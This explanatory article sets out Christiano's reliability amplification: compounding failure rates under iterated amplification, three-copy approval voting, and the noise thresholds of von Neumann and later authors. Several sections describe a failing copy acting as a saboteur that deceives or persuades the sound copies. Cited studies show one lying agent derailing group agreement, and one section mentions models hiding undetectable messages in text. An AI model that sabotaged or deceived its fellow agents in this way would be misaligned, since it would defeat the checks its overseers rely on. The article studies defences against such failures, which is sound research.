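# Failure thresholds and capability costs in reliability amplification

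## What reliability amplification is and why it was proposed

Reliability amplification is the problem of combining several copies of an AI system that occasionally behaves badly into a group that behaves badly much less often. A copy is one separate run of the system, and its failure probability, ε, is the chance that it behaves badly on a given input. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, posed the problem in October 2016 as part of a plan for training AI systems on tasks that people cannot judge directly. The plan builds a strong system out of many calls to a weaker one. Each extra call adds a chance of failure, so this step makes the system less reliable as it makes it more capable. Christiano wanted a second step that would restore reliability without losing the added capability.

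### Iterated amplification

Capability amplification is the step that adds ability. It starts from a policy, a rule (here usually an AI system) that maps observations to actions, and calls that policy many times to get a better result than any single call would give. In Christiano's example, a question-answering system cannot say whether table salt or table sugar is more soluble in water, but a person can work out the answer by planning a series of simpler questions for it. The person asks how to measure solubility and learns that the measure is how much of the substance dissolves in a fixed quantity of water. They then ask how much salt dissolves in a litre (360 grams) and how much sugar (2 kilograms), and conclude that sugar is about six times more soluble. Amplification takes longer than a single call. Christiano imagined a policy that runs in one second and an amplified version that may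 take a whole day.

Few users would wait a day for an answer, so the plan adds distillation, in which developers train a fast model to reproduce the slow combination's behaviour. Distillation is now routine. Redwood Research's *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation* describes training a weaker model on a stronger model's outputs as a cheap way to reproduce most or all of the stronger model's performance. The fast model then replaces the old policy, a person combines many calls to it, and the cycle repeats.

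*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) turned this cycle into a working training procedure called iterated amplification. A person receives a question and asks the current model a subquestion that would help answer it. After a fixed number of such exchanges, the person writes a final answer, and the model trains on the original question and that answer. At first the model answers at random, so it can learn only from questions the person can handle alone. Once it has learned to answer those, the person can use its help with slightly harder ones, and the model learns these in turn. The person and the copies of the model together form the overseer, which provides the answers or ratings used to train the next model. The overseer is always slightly more capable than the model it is training.

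The experiments were small, using five puzzles with exact answers, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64, and a hand-written program in place of the person. The model learned the puzzles almost as quickly as one trained on the true answers, using about twice the computation per question. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question, while ordinary training took tens of millions of solved questions. So errors did not accumulate enough to stop the learning, even though each version of the model learned from answers that earlier versions had helped to produce. But a failure in these puzzles was a wrong symbol, not an attempt to mislead anyone, and Christiano and colleagues left open whether people can split up messy real tasks in this way.

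Christiano calls the ideal that the procedure approximates HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". In HCH, a person answers questions with the help of a machine that answers exactly as that person would if they also had the machine. The result is an endless tree of people consulting copies of themselves.

### How delegation multiplies failures

The argument that iterated amplification is safe is inductive. The person at the start means well. If a group of well-meaning members also behaves well, and training passes the group's good behaviour on to the next model, then every model in the series behaves well, however capable it becomes. But at each step, "behaves well" only means "behaves well with high probability", and the small chance of bad behaviour grows from one step to the next.

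CeSIA's *Iterated Amplification*, a chapter in an AI safety textbook from a French research centre, has the standard example. A model behaves in an unintended way 1% of the time. An amplified system combines ten of its decisions, and any one failure spoils the whole. The whole succeeds only if all ten decisions are sound, so it fails with probability

1 − 0.99^10 ≈ 9.6%.

The next step is distillation, which trains a new model to imitate the combination. Even a perfect imitation reproduces the combination's failures, so the new model fails 9.6% of the time. Ten calls to this model amount to a hundred of the original decisions, each with a 1% chance of failure, so the second combination fails with probability 1 − 0.99^100, or 63.4%. A third round brings the count to a thousand decisions and the failure probability to 99.996%.

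A better starting point delays this by less than one might expect. After n rounds of ten decisions each, the failure probability is

1 − (1 − ε)^(10^n).

While the failure probability is small, each round multiplies it by ten. If the first copy fails once in a million decisions, the failure probability reaches about 1% after four rounds, 63% after six and 99.995% after seven. Making the first copy a thousand times less likely to fail delays these failure rates by only three rounds. This is why Christiano warned that repeated amplification could quickly bring the failure probability close to 1 even if it began exponentially small.

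This arithmetic depends on two questionable assumptions. The first is that any single failure ruins the result. Many wrong subanswers do no harm, because the person notices them or because they turn out not to matter. If only half of all failures do damage, the ten-decision system fails 4.9% of the time instead of 9.6%, which is still almost five times worse than one copy. For the failure probability to stop growing, fewer than one failure in ten would have to do damage. That might hold for honest mistakes, but it is much less likely if the failing copy chooses its answer to mislead the reader, which is the case that worried Christiano.

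The other assumption is that the ten decisions fail independently. If failures cluster, the total failure rate is lower. For example, if all ten decisions always fail together, the result is wrong only 1% of the time. But clustering also makes the remedy less effective, because when every member of a group fails at once, none is left to catch the error.

### The problem statement

Christiano starts with a distribution A over policies that is ε-close to a benign policy, for some ε much smaller than 1. He asks whether one can then implement a distribution A⁺ over policies that is δ-close to a benign policy of similar capability, for some δ much smaller than ε.

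A benign policy is, roughly, one that never works against the people it serves, whatever input it receives. It can be incompetent or make honest mistakes and still be benign. To "implement" A⁺ means to compute its responses to a series of observations within a time limit, such as a day, using any number of copies of A and any other available resources. The statement uses a distribution over policies because the system is partly random, so each new copy is in effect one policy drawn from that distribution.

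"ε-close" means within ε in total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. Suppose a benign system draws a cautious policy 60% of the time and a bold one 40% of the time, while the real system draws the cautious policy 59.5% of the time, the bold one 39.5% and a saboteur 1%. The two systems differ most in the probability of drawing a saboteur, which is 1% for the real system and zero for the benign one. The distance is therefore 0.01, and the real system is 0.01-close to benign.

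The example also shows why one can think of such a system as a simple mixture:

A = (1 − ε) · benign + ε · adversarial.

The copy is assumed to be wholly benign with probability 1 − ε and otherwise to be an adversary that picks the worst available action. Real failures will often be milder, but a scheme that withstands an adversary also withstands ordinary mistakes, so the pessimistic assumption doesn't compromise safety. It does make the task harder than necessary, which may make the analysis less realistic.

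The phrase "similar capability" rules out the trivial solution of a policy that always does nothing, which would be perfectly benign but useless. The group has to stay nearly as capable as its members while failing far less often.

Christiano later gave a more informal example, with copies of himself as the AI system. Suppose that a copy of Paul feels an irresistible urge to watch the world burn on one day in a million. A single copy would have the urge about once in 2,700 years, but a popular AI system runs many copies. With a million copies running, an average of one would have the urge each day. Reliability amplification would combine such copies into a group that has the urge on only one day in a billion.

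Christiano thought the improvement was probably possible because a group of sufficiently reliable copies will hardly ever contain two bad members at once. If 45 copies fail independently, each with a one-in-a-million chance of failing on a given day, the chance that two or more fail on the same day is about one in a billion. The group must still keep a single bad member from swaying the others, and his candidate method was to have three copies deliberate and then vote.

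### Random failures and triggered failures

In the mixture picture, the draw alone determines whether a copy is good or bad, but many real failures depend on the input. A clever argument might persuade a copy of Paul to sabotage the group's work, and if ten copies read the same argument, all ten will sabotage it. Christiano calls such an input an attack and treats defending against it as a separate problem, security amplification.

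An average failure rate doesn't show whether failures are spread across all inputs or concentrated on a few. One system might fail 1% of the time on every input, while another always fails on 1 input in 100 and never on the others. In ordinary use, both fail 1% of the time. If three copies of each system receive the same input, the chance that at least two copies fail is about 3 in 10,000 for the first system. For the second, it is still 1 in 100, because all three copies fail on the same inputs. Anyone who discovers those inputs can also make the second system fail at will.

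For this reason, Christiano measures security by how hard it is to find a bad input rather than how often one turns up. Security amplification should multiply that difficulty with each round. He proposed breaking a large input into pieces so small that no copy receives the whole input. If a particular phrase makes the system fail, a copy that handles one word at a time never receives the full phrase. He later added that his intended method, meta-execution, cannot work on its own, though he still found the basic approach plausible.

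The two problems overlap because a copy in a long computation can produce the magic phrase by accident. If the copies vary their wording at random, this becomes unlikely rather than certain, and reliability amplification can deal with unlikely failures. A defence against attacks would therefore leave some random failures for that method to remove. But no amount of voting among copies helps with an input that corrupts all of them.

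It is unclear how much failure remains once triggered failures are set aside, or where a random failure would come from in a system that is benign on every input. In language models, some could come from sampling, since developers usually run the models with some randomness in the choice of each word, and two runs on the same question can produce different answers. How much of their bad behaviour varies from run to run has to be measured and can't be settled by the definition of ε-close.

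### Why Christiano thought it necessary

Christiano considered reliability amplification completely necessary for schemes like ALBA, his own training scheme at the time, if they rely on imitation or on imitation together with reinforcement learning. The reason is the arithmetic above. An imitator's target is the overseer's behaviour as it stands, failures included, so even flawless training hands each round's losses on to the next. (Pure reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from ratings, may be a partial exception, because an overseer that fails 1% of the time shifts the average rating only slightly.)

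An alternative was to look for a form of capability amplification that never loses reliability. Christiano judged this strictly harder than containing failing copies alone, because the same procedure would also have to solve harder problems. He preferred to work on capability and reliability separately, and he also expected them to need different tools. Breaking tasks into parts might improve both ability and security, while reliability would probably need an entirely different approach.

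If a round of capability amplification combines ten decisions, reliability amplification has to cut the failure probability about tenfold just to keep it from rising, and must do so without cancelling the round's gain in capability. Christiano did not claim to know that this was possible. If it was not, he wrote, cascading failures might well be fatal to any attempt to build a powerful aligned system out of weak aligned ones.

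His hope came from ordinary computing, where a large calculation is also almost certain to contain an error somewhere. Engineers run the calculation three times and take the majority result, which triples the computation but reduces the error rate from ε to something on the order of ε². This method requires a single correct result that the error-free runs will agree on. Copies deliberating about what to do may each choose a different acceptable plan, so there may be no majority until they settle on one.

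## How three copies deliberate and vote

For a single decision, Christiano's procedure has four steps:

1. Draw three copies, A, B and C, independently from the same system.
2. Let them talk for a while, then have each one propose an action.
3. Hold an approval vote, in which each copy may approve as many of the three proposals as it likes.
4. Carry out the proposal with the most approvals, choosing at random if there is a tie.

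Suppose a payroll program has crashed and the copies must choose a repair. A proposes rewriting the faulty line, B proposes restoring yesterday's version, and C, a failing copy, proposes a patch that would also leak salary data. A and B can each recognize that the other's repair would work. If A and B approve both good repairs and C approves only its own, the count is 2–2–1 and the group picks one of the good repairs at random. With one vote each, the three proposals would have tied.

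If no copy fails, all three proposals are acceptable and it doesn't matter which one wins. If two or three copies fail, they can approve each other's proposals and outvote any sound copy. Christiano counts these cases as failures, but their probability is only of order ε², so he largely ignores them.

The remaining case is one failing copy and two sound ones. With three copies, this happens about three times as often as a single copy fails. If the group picked a proposal at random, it would adopt the bad one a third of the time, and its failure probability would again be ε. The vote therefore helps only if sound copies can recognise each other, or recognise good actions, better than chance. Christiano hoped that any appreciable advantage of this kind would reduce failures, and that repeating the procedure could make the reduction large. He added the vote to his published code for ALBA, where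 it runs just before each round of capability amplification.

### The group's failure probability

Christiano gave no formula for the group's failure probability, but his description suggests a simple worked model. Let the recognition error, q, be the chance that two sound copies and one failing copy end up adopting the failing copy's proposal. If the copies fail independently, and two failing copies always mean failure, the group fails with probability

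3ε(1−ε)²q + 3ε²(1−ε) + ε³.

The three terms cover the cases where one, two and three copies fail. For copies that fail 1% of the time and a recognition error of 0.1, they come to 0.294%, 0.030% and 0.0001%. The group fails about 0.32% of the time, roughly a third as often as one copy.

The vote helps when this total is less than ε. Dividing both sides by ε and rearranging gives

3q(1−ε)² < (1−ε)(1−2ε),

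which simplifies to

ε < (1−3q)/(2−3q).

The right-hand side is the failure threshold. A random pick corresponds to q = 1/3, where the threshold is zero and the vote never helps. (The formula even makes the group slightly worse than one copy at that point, because it counts two failing copies as certain failure, while a random pick would still choose the sound proposal a third of the time.)

| Recognition error (q) | Failure threshold | Group failure probability when ε = 1% | Largest possible reduction in failures |
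|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.03% | no fixed limit |
| 0.1 | 41.2% | 0.32% | 3.3 times |
| 0.2 | 28.6% | 0.62% | 1.7 times |
| 0.3 | 9.1% | 0.91% | 1.1 times |
| 1/3 | 0% | 1.01% | none |

For a system that already fails rarely, the small reduction in failures is a bigger problem than a low threshold. Copies that fail 1% of the time are well below the threshold even at q = 0.3, but at that value the vote removes less than a tenth of their failures.

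In the best case, q = 0, the vote fails only when at least two copies fail, so the failure probability falls from ε to about 3ε². The reduction is greater when the copies are more reliable. It is about 34-fold for copies that fail once in a hundred decisions and more than 3,000-fold for copies that fail once in ten thousand. No scheme that fails whenever two of its three copies fail can do better than order ε².

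For any fixed q above zero, the term 3εq dominates once ε is smaller than q. The failure probability then falls only by a constant factor, at most 1/(3q), however reliable the copies are. At q = 0.1, that limit is about 3.3, whether a copy fails once in ten thousand decisions or once in a billion. Christiano thought a constant-factor reduction was the more likely outcome, because sound copies will sometimes miss a bad proposal or fail to agree on a good one. He hoped that the constant would be very good.

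In the earlier example of ten combined decisions, the failure probability had to fall about tenfold to break even. A single vote can do that only if q is below about 1/30. Otherwise the group has to repeat the procedure. At q = 0.1, three groups of three copies, whose decisions then go to a second vote, bring a failure probability of 1% down to 0.1%. This assumes that groups are as good as single copies at spotting a bad proposal, and it takes nine copies. (Larger votes and noisier voters change these thresholds, and a failing copy that is cleverer than the sound ones can raise q.)

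### How often sound copies approve a bad proposal

The value of q depends on how freely the sound copies give their approval. Suppose that they always approve each other's proposals, that each approves the failing copy's proposal with probability b, and that the failing copy approves only its own. If both sound copies are fooled, the bad proposal wins 3–2–2. If one is fooled, all three proposals tie at two approvals and the bad one wins a third of the time. So

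q = b² + 2b(1−b)/3 = (2b + b²)/3.

The vote beats a random pick only if b is below about 41%. q falls below 1/30 only if each sound copy rejects the bad proposal at least about 95% of the time. If the sound copies approve everything, the failing copy always wins, because only it withholds approval from the other proposals.

In *Voting or Consensus?*, Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025) tested approval voting with three agents that ran on the same Llama 3 model and played different experts. The agents so often approved every answer that 59% of the discussions ended without a decision. On a multiple-choice knowledge test, only about 27% of discussions were settled at the first vote. Christiano's rule would break such ties at random, which is harmless when all the agents are sound. But if one agent were a saboteur and the others approved every answer, the saboteur's vote would decide the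 outcome.

In another test, Kaesberg and colleagues showed the agents a wrong final answer written by a different model, and the agents challenged it 75% of the time. If b is 25%, as this suggests, q is about 0.19, and a vote can reduce failures by a factor of at most 1.8. This estimate of q is rough. The wrong answers were not written to mislead, so a saboteur might fool the same voters more often. But Llama 3 dates from 2024, and current models are much better at finding mistakes.

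Newer models can still be vulnerable to a false claim they cannot check. Yan, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *When Truth Is Distributed*, gave five agents partial views of a story in which people move an object, and asked where it ended up. Together, the agents had enough information to work it out. The groups ran on GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-v4-pro or Grok-4.5, with little or no reasoning before each answer. When every agent was honest, at least three of the four agents without the key evidence reached the right answer in 72.5% of runs. When the agent that had seen the last move lied about it, this fell to 14.17%. About half of the failed groups settled on the false location, and the rest reached no decision.

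One deceiver against four honest agents did this much damage partly because it had evidence the others lacked. Christiano's copies all receive the same input and can check each other's claims against it, so their q should be lower. How much lower depends on the task. A copy can rerun a calculation, but if another copy reports what it found in a long search, checking the report may mean repeating the search.

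### Whether talking first helps

The copies talk before they vote so that the sound ones can find a plan they can all accept and have a chance to expose a bad one. But talking also gives a failing copy time to persuade the sound ones.

Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, compared debate, in which three copies read each other's answers, with three copies reconsidering alone for the same number of rounds. They tested three open models with roughly 8 to 10 billion parameters. Three rounds of debate improved accuracy by at most about one percentage point over a plain vote on the initial answers. All three copies also agreed on a wrong answer more often after debate than after reconsidering alone, by 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points.

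Batra and colleagues measured how much independence was left by calculating ρ, the correlation between the copies' successes and failures. Three voters have the error-correcting power of 3/(1 + 2ρ) independent ones. On questions where the copies had disagreed at first, they were equivalent to 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters after twelve rounds of debate, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 when they reconsidered alone. The vote added almost nothing after the debate because the three copies were nearly always right or wrong together.

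The copies also often gave in to the others before writing out any new reasoning. In one test, the researchers stopped a copy as soon as it had read the others' messages and made it answer immediately. When a copy of Qwen3.5-9B changed its answer in debate, this immediate answer matched its final one 65% of the time, compared with 22% when the copy reconsidered alone. The reasoning in the other copies' messages influenced the reader about twice as much as their answers alone, so a failing copy that argues well could win the others over to a wrong answer.

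Discussion can still lead a group to the right answer when a plain vote would fail. In the model of group discussion in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026), this can happen under some conditions even if most members start out wrong. The outcome depends on how accurate each agent is and how often agents withhold dissenting views. Recovery requires the dissenters to speak up, and in the experiments, instructions changed how often they did.

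Larger models may also handle discussion better. *L-MAD* (2026) compared debate formats for legal questions. Models with 30 billion parameters or more generally did better when they negotiated a shared conclusion than when they voted. Models with 8 billion did better with a vote, because in negotiation they tended to adopt the first or dominant line of argument. Current frontier systems may therefore lose less of their independence in discussion than the smaller models, which lost nearly all of it.

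As a simple precaution, each copy can write down a proposal before it reads anything from the others. This reverses the order of Christiano's second step. When Kaesberg and colleagues had every agent draft its own answer first, accuracy on a reasoning test rose by 3.3%. It rose by 7.4% when the agents saw only one another's previous solutions, without open discussion. The copies can still talk afterwards, and the group can compare the final vote with the original proposals to see which copies changed their positions.

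### Agreement among many good answers

An open-ended task may have no single right result for a majority to settle on. Agreement doesn't guarantee correctness in ordinary computing either. McAllister, Sun and Vouk (1987) recognised in *Reliability of Voting in Fault-Tolerant Software Systems for Small Output Spaces* that two faulty versions of a program can agree by chance on a wrong output when only a few outputs are possible.

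Christiano's example has 99 good answers and one bad one, and each copy picks one of the hundred at random. Three copies pick three different answers 97% of the time, so there is usually no majority. When two copies match, their shared answer is still bad 1% of the time. If copies with good answers can't agree with each other at all, nothing distinguishes the bad answer from the good ones, and the failure probability stays at 1% however many copies take part.

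Under approval voting, the copies do not have to pick the same answer, as long as a copy that chose one good answer can recognize that another is also good. The copies have to judge the answers, because counting matches would not show that two different answers are both good.

Language models can struggle to agree even when the choice does not matter. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) gave each agent a number between 0 and 50 and asked the group to settle on any one of those numbers within 50 rounds. No agent had a reason to prefer its own. Without saboteurs, only 41.6% of runs succeeded. The larger model, Qwen3-14B, succeeded in 67.4% of runs and the smaller Qwen3-8B in 15.8%. Merely warning agents that saboteurs might exist reduced the larger model's success from 75.4% to 59.1%. Real saboteurs mostly prevented agreement and rarely steered the group to an invalid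 number.

Christiano's procedure always has to act, so a stalled discussion can still lead to a bad decision. If the sound copies cannot agree and each copy approves only its own proposal, the three proposals tie and the failing copy's wins a third of the time. A saboteur can therefore raise q to 1/3 without convincing either sound copy.

Fixed rules imposed on agents can help them agree. Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, also found that language-model agents failed to reach agreements that classical distributed computing theory shows are achievable. Adding filters from that theory, which restrict how agents use the messages they receive, improved agreement.

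Another option is to let the group refuse to answer. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) describes a method for several models, some of which may be malicious. With three models, two of them safe, the method draws a candidate answer from one model at random and calculates how likely each model was to produce it. It accepts the candidate with a probability equal to the average of the two lowest likelihoods divided by the average of all three, so it almost never accepts an answer that only one model would give. After rejecting a set number of candidates, it abstains.

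The probability of an unsafe output is at most the average risk of the two safest models multiplied by the number of attempts. More attempts make abstaining less likely but raise this limit. If the two safe models' output distributions overlap by 20%, the chance of abstaining after ten attempts is at most 35%. Kalai and colleagues tested the method on 30 image requests, with one of three sources hiding a card number in its pictures. The method never returned a picture with a hidden number, and with four attempts it never abstained.

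The method has the same weakness as Christiano's example. If sound models rarely produce similar answers, it almost always abstains, and the researchers warn that language models may overlap very little on long outputs. It also can't filter out a bad answer that all the models are equally likely to give. In the 99-answers case, every copy has the same 1% chance of giving the same bad answer, so the method is as likely to accept that answer as any good one, and the failure probability stays at 1%.

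### Plans that take many steps

Most useful work takes more than one decision, and holding a new vote before each action can fail if the copies have different plans in mind. Suppose three copies, A, B and C, are writing a large program and each has thought of a different design. The group votes for A's first step. B and C don't know what A intended to do next, so they can neither continue the design nor judge whether A's later steps serve it. The group then depends on A, and voting no longer protects it if A fails halfway through.

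Christiano's remedy is a consensus private state. The copies must be able to develop together a state that serves the same purpose as any plan or understanding one copy could form in private, so that if one fails, the others can continue. He would also accept a weaker version in which any two copies can build such a state, provided the third can arbitrate if one of the pair later fails.

This condition looked demanding in 2016, but language models make part of it easy to meet. *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) showed that ordinary chat systems keep no private state between turns. Such a system may choose a secret word while reasoning, but the interface then discards the reasoning, so the system no longer has the word on the next turn. The systems became consistent when the researchers gave them private written notes that carried over between turns. In such systems,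 any plan that lasts has to be in text, which another copy of the same model can read.

Written reasoning also transfers well between models. In *Reasoning that Travels*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave weaker models the reasoning of stronger ones on the same problems. With the full text, the weaker models came within 0.2 percentage points of the stronger model's accuracy on competition mathematics and within 3.6 points on logic puzzles. Much of this could be copying, since the full text usually contains the answer. Partial reasoning is more like an unfinished plan, and when the weaker models could continue from it, 88% of their first successes in mathematics came before the answer had appeared in the text.

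Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test, on long tasks, in *The Handoff Tax*. They interrupted programming agents partway through real software repairs and had another model finish the work. When the weaker GPT-5.6 Luna took over from the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol, it solved 81.0% of the tasks with Sol's full record and 75.4% with only the edited files. The record evidently held useful information missing from the files. In the other direction, Sol solved 67.5% with Luna's record and 79.7% without it, so a poor record reduced the stronger model's success rate. Copies of one model should find each other's notes easier to use than these mixed pairs did, though the study did not test this.

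A shared plan is useful only if the failing copy has not corrupted it. In Yan and colleagues' experiments, the false report kept spreading through honest agents after the deceiver had left the discussion. Presenting joint notes as a copy's own memory could make this worse. Batra and colleagues found that models gave a passage considerably more weight when it was labeled as their own writing.

Reading the notes carefully may not be enough either. Written reasoning does not always reflect how a model reached its decision, and Kalai and colleagues cite proofs that a model can hide messages in ordinary text that no inspection can detect. For language models, then, sharing the plan is the easier part of Christiano's remedy. The sound copies also have to check each addition before it enters the common notes, so every step of a long task adds another chance of a recognition error, and the checking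 takes time they could have spent on the task.

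## The failure rate below which a vote helps

The failure threshold is easiest to derive for a question with two possible answers, one right and one wrong. Three copies answer independently, and the group adopts the answer that at least two of them give. The group only counts answers, so the recognition error is zero and the earlier formula for the group's failure probability reduces to

3ε² − 2ε³.

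The vote therefore lowers the failure probability by

ε − (3ε² − 2ε³) = ε(1−ε)(1−2ε).

Only the last factor can be negative. The vote helps when ε is below 1/2, changes nothing at 1/2 and does harm above it.

The vote reduces a failure probability of 1% to 0.03%, and 10% to 2.8%. At 40% it barely helps, lowering the probability to 35.2%. At 60% it raises the probability to 64.8%. Repeating the vote, with three groups of three and so on, pushes the result further in the same direction. After five rounds, which take 243 copies, 40% has fallen to 2.8% and 60% has risen to 97.2%.

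In an online exchange with the researcher Wei Dai, Christiano wrote that reliability amplification raises the success probability "for any fixed input, assuming the success probability starts off high enough". When there are two possible answers, "high enough" means above 1/2.

The condition "for any fixed input" matters because a vote can make a system worse even when its average failure rate is below 1/2. Suppose a system fails 2% of the time on four questions out of five, and 60% of the time on the fifth. Its average failure rate is 13.6%. A vote among three copies lowers the average slightly, to 13.1%. But a very large vote gets nearly all the easy questions right and nearly all the hard ones wrong, so the average rises toward 20%.

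### More than two possible answers

When there are many possible answers, a vote can help even if each copy fails more than half the time. A plurality vote picks the most common answer, even if it falls short of a majority, so the vote can help as long as the right answer is more likely than any single wrong one.

When there are more than two possible answers, whether voting helps depends on how the wrong answers are distributed as well as on the failure probability ε. Suppose each copy gives the right answer 30% of the time, so ε = 70%. If the other 70% is spread over seven wrong answers at 10% each, a vote among three copies (with ties going to the first copy's answer) reduces the failure probability to 65.8%, and a large enough vote brings it close to zero. If one wrong answer has 50% and two others have 10% each, the same three-copy vote raises the failure probability to 71.8%, and a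 large vote fails almost every time.

*Reliable computation by large-alphabet formulas in the presence of noise* (Tan, Ho and Chuang, 2024) proves that under repeated plurality votes, the answer that starts out most likely eventually dominates, however small its lead, provided the voting itself is reliable enough. If there are q possible answers and errors are spread evenly over the wrong ones, the right answer leads whenever ε is below (q−1)/q, which is 50% for two answers and 90% for ten.

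For a single small vote, the rule is only approximate. If the right answer has a 30% chance, one wrong answer 40% and three others 10% each, a vote among three copies raises the right answer's chance to 30.6%. But the leading wrong answer gains more, and it wins once the vote is repeated enough times.

### How many votes it takes

Let γ be the gap between the probability of the right answer and that of its closest rival. If N copies vote, the right answer leads that rival by γN votes on average. The random variation in that lead grows only as √N. The lead is reliable once γN is several times √N, so N must be several times 1/γ². Halving the gap therefore quadruples the number of copies needed.

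For example, suppose each copy has a 30% chance of giving the right answer and a 10% chance of giving the most common wrong answer. With 36 copies, the right answer's expected lead is two standard deviations above zero. If the chances are 21% and 19%, the same margin takes about 4,000 copies.

When there are only two answers, γ equals 1 − 2ε. Sun (2025), in *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities*, derived a bound for this case: a vote among 2n + 1 copies fails with probability at most

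(4ε(1−ε))ⁿ = (1−γ²)ⁿ.

By this bound, 29 copies are enough to bring a failure probability of 10% down to one in a million. Starting from 40% takes 679 copies, and starting from 49% takes about 69,000. The bound slightly overstates the number of copies needed, but the pattern is right. Going from 40% to 49% shrinks the distance from 50% tenfold and increases the number of copies about a hundredfold.

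In the same formula, each extra pair of copies multiplies the bound by a constant factor below 1, so well below the threshold a few extra copies make the vote much more reliable. All of these figures assume that the copies fail independently, and copies of one model often do not.

### When the vote itself can fail

So far we have assumed perfect counting, but an AI call that reads the three answers and reports the majority answer may make mistakes. In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, the mathematician John von Neumann (1952) worked out what happens when the voter is as fallible as the other components. He wanted to know how a computer or a brain could carry out a long chain of operations when every part sometimes misfires.

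One of his basic parts is the majority gate. It has three inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs the value that at least two of them have. With probability η the gate garbles the result and outputs the opposite. Let p be the failure probability of each input, which starts at ε and changes with every vote. The output is wrong if most inputs are wrong and the gate works, or if most inputs are right and the gate garbles the result. The new failure probability is therefore

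(1−η)(3p² − 2p³) + η(1 − 3p² + 2p³) = η + (1−2η)(3p² − 2p³).

If p is 1/2, the output also fails half the time, whatever η is. The question is what happens just below 1/2. If the curve is steeper than 1 at that point, a failure probability slightly under 1/2 comes out lower than it went in, and repeated votes keep lowering it. If the slope is less than 1, each vote moves it back toward 1/2. The slope at p = 1/2 is

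(1−2η)(6p − 6p²) = (3/2)(1−2η),

which is greater than 1 only if η is below 1/6, or about 16.7%.

Above that limit, a vote doesn't help at any starting value. The curve is convex (it bends upward) between 0 and 1/2, so if it isn't steeper than the line "output equals input" at 1/2, it lies above that line over the whole range. Each vote then increases the error, and after many votes the output is no better than a coin toss.

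Below the limit, the vote helps only over part of the range. The curve crosses the line at a lower point,

p₀ = ½(1 − √((1−6η)/(1−2η))) ≈ η + 3η²,

and repeated votes bring any failure probability under 1/2 to that level, from above or below.

| Chance that the voter garbles the result (η) | Failure probability after many votes |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 1.03% |
| 5% | 5.9% |
| 10% | 14.6% |
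| 15% | 31.1% |
| 16.7% or more | 50% |

The group's failure rate never falls below η, because the last gate can turn a correct verdict into a wrong one and no later gate can correct it. For copies that rarely fail, this floor matters more than the 1/6 limit. If copies fail once in a thousand decisions and the voter errs once in a hundred, the group fails about once in a hundred, ten times as often as a single copy.

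Von Neumann avoided the floor with a method he called multiplexing. Each message travels on a bundle of many lines, and the machine reads it as a 1 if nearly all the lines carry a 1, and as a 0 if nearly all carry a 0. No single gate produces the final result, so a few faulty gates cannot ruin it. With enough lines, the designer can make the chance of a wrong result as small as desired, even though η stays fixed. Each computing step spreads errors among the lines, so the machine needs voting gates after each step to correct them. It also has to shuffle the lines between votes, because lines that come from the same gate fail together.

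### From 0.73% to the exact limits

A useful machine must compute as well as vote, and von Neumann's first threshold for such a machine was much lower than 1/6. In a voting step, all three inputs should have the same value, so one wrong input doesn't change the majority. The inputs to a computing step can correctly differ, and a single wrong one may change the output. In the worst case, the error probabilities of the three inputs add up. Von Neumann alternated the two kinds of step and found that voting could correct the errors added by computing if η was below 0.73%, with a final failure probability of up to 6%. To keep that probability at 2%, η could be no more than 0.41%.

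He wrote that 0.0073 had "no absolute significance", since more voting between computing steps would relax it. He considered this construction impractical because it roughly tripled the number of gates with every extra step in the chain.

Hajek and Weller (1991), in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise for Reliable Computation by Formulas*, closed the gap by proving that with three-input gates of any kind, 1/6 is the exact limit for computation as well as for voting. Below it, enough layers of voting between computing steps keep the failure probability under a fixed level less than 1/2, however long the computation is. At or above it, long computations lose the information in their inputs. Even a single bit cannot be stored through many layers, and no other three-input gate stores it better than the majority gate.

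Hajek and Weller's construction relies on gates they call "reliably unreliable", meaning that every gate fails at exactly the known rate η. If the designer knows only that gates fail at a rate of at most η, the limit on η is between 8.4% and 16.7%.

Voters that read more answers can tolerate more noise. Evans and Schulman (2003), in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise of k-Input Gates for Reliable Computation*, found the exact limit for any odd number of inputs k:

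β = 1/2 − 2^(k−2) / (k · C(k−1, (k−1)/2)),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The slope argument gives the same result. A perfect vote among five has a slope of 15/8 at p = 1/2, compared with 3/2 for three, and the limit is half of 1 minus the reciprocal of the slope. For five inputs that is 7/30.

| Inputs to each gate | Largest tolerable η |
|---|---|
| 2 | 8.9% |
| 3 | 16.7% |
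| 5 | 23.3% |
| 7 | 27.1% |
| 9 | 29.7% |
| 101 | 43.8% |

Unger (2007) proved in *Noise threshold for universality of 2-input gates* that the exact threshold for two inputs is (3−√7)/4. Even numbers of inputs needed a different proof because the votes can tie.

A larger choice of answers has mixed effects. Tan and colleagues studied gates that carry one of q symbols and, when they fail, output one of the wrong symbols at random. With very many inputs per gate, the limit approaches (q−1)/q, so a voter choosing among ten symbols could err almost 90% of the time. With only three inputs, more symbols can make voting less robust. For prime q, the noise level below which any lead for the right symbol is enough is

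(q−1)/(q(q+1)).

This threshold is 1/6 (16.7%) for two or three symbols, but only 13.3% for five and 10.7% for seven. It falls because three voters with many options rarely match, so there is often no majority. Above the threshold, voting still works if the right symbol starts with a big enough lead, up to a limit of (q−1)/(5q−4) for q symbols, which is 19% for five.

Tan and colleagues also tried using an extra symbol as an error flag. Their two-input gate outputs the shared value when its inputs agree and the flag when they conflict. If one input is a flag, the gate outputs the other input. This lets two-input gates tolerate noise up to 1/6, nearly double Unger's limit for gates that must always output 0 or 1.

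### What carries over to AI calls

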